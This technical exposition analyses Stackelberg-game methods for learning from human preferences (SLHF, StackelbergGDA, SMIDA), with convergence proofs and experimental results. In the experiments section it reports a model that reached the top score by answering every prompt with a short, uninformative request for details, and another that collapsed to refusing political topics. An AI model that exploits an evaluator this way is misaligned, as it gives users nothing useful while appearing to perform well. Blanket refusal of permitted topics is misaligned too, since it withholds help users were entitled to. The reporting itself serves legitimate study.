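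Fix a prompt and a leader's response y. The follower wants a high win rate and a small divergence from ω₀, so its best reply has the familiar form

ω*(y′|x, y) = ω₀(y′|x, y) · exp( p(y′ ≻ y)/τ_F ) / Z_F(x, y).

Putting this reply into the payoff gives the value of the leader's response once the follower has answered it:

v(x, y) = −τ_F log E[ exp( −p(y ≻ y′)/τ_F ) ], with y′ drawn from ω₀.

This value approaches the lowest win rate of y as τ_F goes to zero, and the average win rate against the reference as τ_F grows. The leader then solves an RLHF problem in which v is the reward, so

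π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( v(x, y)/τ_L ) / Z_L(x).

In the example, with uniform references and both penalties at 0.1, the values of A, B and C are 0.473, 0.438 and 0.349. The leader's policy is about (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), so the penalty makes the leader randomise again.

The uniqueness proof in the SLHF paper mistakenly uses only the win rate against ω* as the leader's reward. It leaves out the follower's KL penalty, even though that penalty varies between responses. The equilibrium is still unique, but the formula in the proof would incorrectly give it as (0.57, 0.32, 0.11). Formenti and colleagues derive a closed form that includes the missing term.

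### StackelbergGDA and its guarantee

StackelbergGDA is gradient descent-ascent with two step sizes. Each step computes

π ← π + η_L ∇_π J(π, ω),  ω ← ω − η_F ∇_ω J(π, ω)

from the old values of both policies, and then projects the results back onto valid probabilities. The follower's step size η_F is larger than η_L, following the two-timescale theory of Lin and colleagues.

When the policies are tables of probabilities, J is concave in π and convex in ω. Pásztor and colleagues combine this with a standard result to conclude that the average iterates come within ε of the equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations. Such results usually assume bounded gradients, so the probabilities must also be kept away from zero, where the gradient of the KL penalty is infinite. The paper leaves convergence of the last iterate as an open problem.

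KL(π ‖ π₀) is strongly convex in ordinary Euclidean distance, because its second derivative in each probability is 1/π(y|x), which is never less than 1. The paper attributes the difficulty to a lack of strong convexity, but the actual cause is that 1/π(y|x) has no upper limit, so no constant L bounds how fast the gradient changes. The follower has a second problem, because the payoff weights the follower's reply to y by the leader's probability of giving y. As that probability approaches zero, so does the curvature for the follower's reply.

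### Influence in one direction

The formula for ω* does not contain π, so the follower's best reply to a given answer is the same however often the leader gives that answer. The leader's policy determines only which answers the follower has to reply to.

This makes the game much easier than the one in NLHF, where a change in one policy changes the other's best response, which in turn changes the first policy's best response. In SLHF, the follower's progress affects the leader, but what the follower should learn does not depend on the leader's progress, so the two policies cannot keep spiraling as they do in the xy game.

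Once the follower has learned its replies, the leader maximises

V(π) = E_π[ v(x, y) ] − τ_L KL(π ‖ π₀),

and v no longer changes. This is an ordinary RLHF objective, to which the ascent argument for one policy applies. One could therefore train the follower first and the leader afterwards, as two separate single-player problems. Training both together saves time only if the leader can learn something useful from an unfinished follower.

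In StackelbergGDA, the leader also affects how fast the follower learns, but not the policy it converges to. The payoff weights replies by the leader's probabilities, so the follower learns slowly how to reply to answers the leader rarely gives.

### Why SMIDA's last iterate converges

Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA), the algorithm of Formenti and colleagues, removes this link and replaces the projected gradient steps with multiplicative ones. Their theory covers any fixed payoff that depends on the prompt, the leader's response and the follower's reply. The version below uses SLHF's win rates, with the signs converted so that the leader maximises. Both policies start at their references, and the follower's update is

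ωₜ₊₁(y′|x, y) ∝ ωₜ(y′|x, y)^(1 − η_Fτ_F) · ω₀(y′|x, y)^(η_Fτ_F) · exp( η_F p(y′ ≻ y) ).

Take logarithms and let eₜ(y′) = log ωₜ(y′|x, y) − log ω*(y′|x, y) be the error for one reply. The closed form gives log ω* = log ω₀ + p/τ_F plus a constant, so the update maps ω* to itself. Subtracting the two equations leaves

eₜ₊₁(y′) = (1 − η_Fτ_F) · eₜ(y′) + constant.

The constant comes from making the probabilities sum to one, and it is the same for every reply. Measuring the error by its spread, the largest eₜ(y′) minus the smallest, removes the constant. At each step the spread is multiplied by exactly 1 − η_Fτ_F, whatever the leader does.

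The spread also limits the KL divergence between ωₜ and ω*, in either direction. The probabilities in ωₜ and ω* both sum to one, so eₜ is positive for some replies and negative for others, unless it is zero for all of them. No single error can then exceed the spread. The divergence is an average of these errors, so it can't exceed the spread either.

The leader's update has the same form, but its reward is the value of each answer against the current follower:

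vₜ(x, y) = E[ p(y ≻ y′) ] + τ_F KL( ωₜ ‖ ω₀ ), with y′ drawn from ωₜ(·|x, y).

The same algebra that produced the closed form shows how wrong this reward is:

vₜ(x, y) − v(x, y) = τ_F KL( ωₜ ‖ ω* ).

Until the follower converges, every answer therefore looks at least as strong as it is. Let D ≤ 1 be the largest difference in win rate between two replies to the same answer. The follower's initial spread is at most D/τ_F, so the error in the leader's reward is at most D(1 − η_Fτ_F)^t.

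Now let Mₜ be the spread of log πₜ − log π*, taken at the prompt where it is largest. Subtracting the equilibrium from the leader's update gives

Mₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − η_Lτ_L) · Mₜ + η_L D (1 − η_Fτ_F)^t.

The first term is the contraction that a single policy would have on a fixed reward. The second is a disturbance from the follower, which dies out at the follower's own rate. Writing q_L and q_F for the two contraction factors and adding up the disturbances gives

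Mₜ ≤ q_L^t · M₀ + η_L D · (q_L^t − q_F^t)/(q_L − q_F).

The theorem assumes finitely many prompts and responses, references that give every response some probability, positive penalties, and step sizes with

0 < η_Lτ_L < η_Fτ_F ≤ 1.

Under these conditions, the last iterate converges to the unique equilibrium. The leader's KL divergence from it is at most a constant times (1 − η_Lτ_L)^t, and the follower's is at most a constant times (1 − η_Fτ_F)^t. Both bounds hold for either direction of the divergence. This answers the open question about SLHF, at least for tabular policies and exact win rates.

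In the three-response cycle, with both penalties set to 0.1, η_L = 1 and η_F = 5, the follower's error halves at every step, while the leader's is multiplied by 0.9.

| Step | Follower's error | Leader's error | Leader's A | Leader's B | Leader's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.23 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 33.9% | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 35.4% | 34.9% | 29.7% |
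| 10 | 0.004 | 0.46 | 43.9% | 35.9% | 20.2% |
| 30 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 | 49.3% | 35.5% | 15.2% |

After one step the leader slightly favours B, because the untrained follower draws its replies uniformly and B has the highest average win rate. From the second step on, the follower answers B with A, which beats it, often enough that the leader favours A. Once the disturbance has died out, cutting the leader's error by a factor of 100 takes 44 steps, as it did for a single policy with a fixed reward.

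The leader converges even if the follower is slower, but at the follower's rate. The disturbance vanishes for any positive step sizes with η_Lτ_L and η_Fτ_F below 1. In the quadratic example of a faster adversary, by contrast, the players diverged if the follower was slower than the leader. The permitted step sizes also don't shrink as the number of responses grows, whereas EGPO's do. With η_Fτ_F = 1, the follower reaches its best reply in one step.

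### From tables to language models

The linear rate is proved for policies stored as tables, with a separate entry for each probability. With the earlier vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so the follower needs nearly 10⁹⁴ probabilities per prompt, one for every reply to every response. Each step of SMIDA needs exact averages over them, so the theorem does not cover win rates estimated from samples. If a game is small enough to store, the closed form gives the answer without any training. The proof is therefore mainly useful as a guide to why the dynamics should be stable.

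Using neural networks also restores the leader's influence on the follower. A follower with limited capacity has to prioritize fitting the answers it is trained on, and those come from the leader. The language-model version of StackelbergGDA uses one network for both roles, so any update to the leader also changes the follower. To act as the follower, the network receives the prompt, its own first answer and an instruction to improve it.

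This version minimises the sum of two policy-gradient losses, with the follower's loss weighted by κ, the intended ratio of the step sizes. The printed loss has the wrong sign on the follower's KL penalty, presumably because of a misprint, and would reward the follower for moving away from its reference policy.

Formenti and colleagues use two separate networks for their neural version of SMIDA. Early runs were very sensitive to the learning rates and often showed an instability that the tabular theory does not predict. The usual warm-up did not help. They fixed the problem by starting both networks at the same learning rate and gradually raising the follower's to 2.5 times the leader's.

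The final settings satisfy the theorem's inequality only formally. With a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and a penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the leader's contraction factor would be 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁹, and reducing its error 100-fold would take more than a billion steps, whereas the run had 500. The networks learn much faster than that because AdamW rescales every step, which also means that the product of learning rate and penalty no longer measures a rate of contraction.

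### How StackelbergGDA performs

Pásztor and colleagues first tested the method with Qwen2.5-0.5B on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated each attribute as an annotator, trained a reward model for each, and defined p(y ≻ y′) as the share of the five models that score y at least as high as y′. For complexity and verbosity, lower ratings count as better. For 57% of validation prompts, these preferences contained at least one cycle among 20 responses.

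The comparison includes Nash-MD and RLOO, a policy-gradient method for ordinary RLHF. Each model trained for 1,000 steps, with settings chosen by win rate against the initial model. The table shows how often the preference model favoured each row's answers. The last row comes from a separate test, in which the follower refined the other model's answer instead of its own leader's.

| | Against the initial model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
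|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| SLHF leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| SLHF follower, refining its leader's answer | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| SLHF follower, refining the other model's answer | 80.3% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The leader ties with Nash-MD, and the follower beats both, winning 60.5% of the time against the leader. However, the follower's response requires an extra generation, and the preference model used for scoring was also used in training.

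The last two lines are a problem for the game-theoretic explanation. In a cycle, a follower gains by tailoring its reply to the answer it has to beat, but reading the rival answer raises the follower's win rate by less than one percentage point. The follower seems to have learned to write better answers in general instead of a specific reply to each rival answer.

The weight κ may be part of the reason. At κ = 5, the follower's loss counts five times as much as the leader's in the shared network. With that setting, the follower's win rate against the initial model on validation prompts was 80.6% and the leader's was 72.3%. At κ = 1, the win rates were 78.4% and 76.1%, so most of the gap disappeared.

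The leader's tie with Nash-MD did not hold with longer training or larger models. The leader won only 37.7% of comparisons with Nash-MD for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 36.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The followers roughly tied with Nash-MD, at 51.1% and 49.3%. The 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped after 2,000 steps, so its run had not converged.

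In a run at κ = 1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85% against its initial version, the highest score in that test, by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Such answers score well on low verbosity and low complexity. Good optimisation had led the policy to exploit a weakness in the preference model, and no convergence theorem for the game would prevent this.

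Generating more answers helped SLHF modestly. When both sides produced N answers and were scored on their best answer for each attribute, SLHF's average win rate against the initial model rose from 73.8% with one answer to 77.3% with two, then fell to 76.5% with five. Nash-MD stayed near 72%. RLOO fell from 59.4% to 33.8% because it had collapsed to a stock refusal to discuss politics, so extra answers didn't help it.

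The largest experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received only supervised training, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged pairs of responses. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on IFEval, which uses a program to check explicit requirements such as length limits.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
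| DPO from the same starting model | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| SLHF leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| SLHF follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The DPO model learned from frontier models' completions and feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. The follower's second drafts do best with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge but break more instructions than the initial model's answers. Part of that decline was there before training, since the initial model also drops to 59.9% when it plays the follower.

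None of these experiments measures the distance to the equilibrium. For the small models, the selected penalty was 0.001. At that strength, each difference of 0.1 between two replies' win rates multiplies the odds between them by e¹⁰⁰ in the closed-form policy. A thousand gradient steps are unlikely to get close to such a policy.

### What SMIDA's language models were for

Formenti and colleagues use the same game with a different payoff. Five preference models, trained on separate data, judge each pair of responses. The follower is rewarded for writing a reply on which the five disagree, and the leader for writing answers that leave little room for disagreement. Pairs on which the models disagree are candidates for extra human labels. An evaluator corrected with those labels should be harder to exploit, although the paper does not test this.

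The five models' average prediction was wrong more often when the models disagreed more. It matched the preference of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model used as a stand-in for the true preference, on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth of the data with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

The leader and follower both started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained on 2,000 prompts. On new prompts, 33.7% of their pairs exceeded a disagreement threshold, compared with 10.0% for the untrained models. Of all their pairs, 9.6% both exceeded the threshold and reversed the oracle's preference, compared with 4.4% for the untrained models.

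This is a gain per generated pair, but human labels are usually scarcer than generated pairs. Of the pairs above the threshold, 29.7% of the trained models' contained an error, while the figures above imply about 44% for the untrained models. Without the threshold, the rates were 19.4% for the trained models and 34.3% for the untrained ones. A developer with a fixed number of labels would therefore have found more errors by labelling the untrained models' output. The trained models' pairs would need some other advantage, such as revealing errors that matter more in later training.

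In another test, the follower trained against a fixed leader. According to the tabular theory, this should make no difference, because the follower's best replies don't depend on the leader's policy. But on IFEval, the follower from the full game satisfied all of a prompt's requirements 35.1% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the follower trained against the fixed leader. Unless this gap is due to variation between runs, the leader influences what a neural follower learns.

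The leader also wrote reasonable answers, although its training never rewarded it for being preferred. The oracle preferred its answers to an NLHF model's in 54.9% of comparisons and to an SLHF leader's in 50.7%. With 500 prompts, the standard error is at most about 2.2 points, so the second result is a tie. The models' training was also unequal, since SMIDA's leader took 500 optimiser steps and could write up to 1,500 tokens, while the other two took 63 steps and could write up to 512.

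### Games with a reward model

Other Stackelberg methods make the reward model one of the players. In STA-RLHF (2024), as Cai and colleagues describe it in their survey, the policy leads and the reward model follows. The reward model adapts to the policy, so each influences the other. This resembles iterative RLHF, where developers retrain the reward model on the policy's responses.

*Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) splits the policy's true gradient into the usual policy gradient and a term for how the policy steers the reward model's future parameters. Standard iterative RLHF drops the steering term, and Gauthier and colleagues show that this can lead to what they call alignment collapse. In SLHF with tables, the corresponding term is zero because the leader's policy doesn't affect the best replies.

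The designer of the reward can also move first, as in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The language model then maximises the reward it receives minus a KL penalty, so its response is the RLHF policy π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. The designer knows the user's utility but may give the model a different reward, as long as it lies between 0 and a bound B.

Suppose the reference policy gives a biased answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, using these utilities as rewards raises the neutral answer's probability to only 0.23, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the probability to 0.69 and the expected utility to 1.69.

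For two answers, lowering β to ⅓ would have the same effect. With more answers, the best reward is B for every answer whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's expected utility, which is 1.69 in the example.

Bisection can find this threshold without gradient dynamics, because for each prompt the threshold is the only root of a decreasing function. Each step halves the remaining interval. However, the function is an average over the reference policy's responses, and the experiments estimate it from ten samples, so in practice sampling error limits the accuracy rather than the number of bisection steps.

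The experiments use a smoothed threshold to guide 8-billion-parameter models while they generate text. The method had the highest average reward in every setting. GPT-4 rated its answers as better than or equal to those of three alternatives in 67% to 70% of comparisons on average. Ties count in its favour, so a method that was only as good as the alternatives would also score above 50%. The user's utility came from a learned reward model, so the designer's information in this game is only as accurate as that model.
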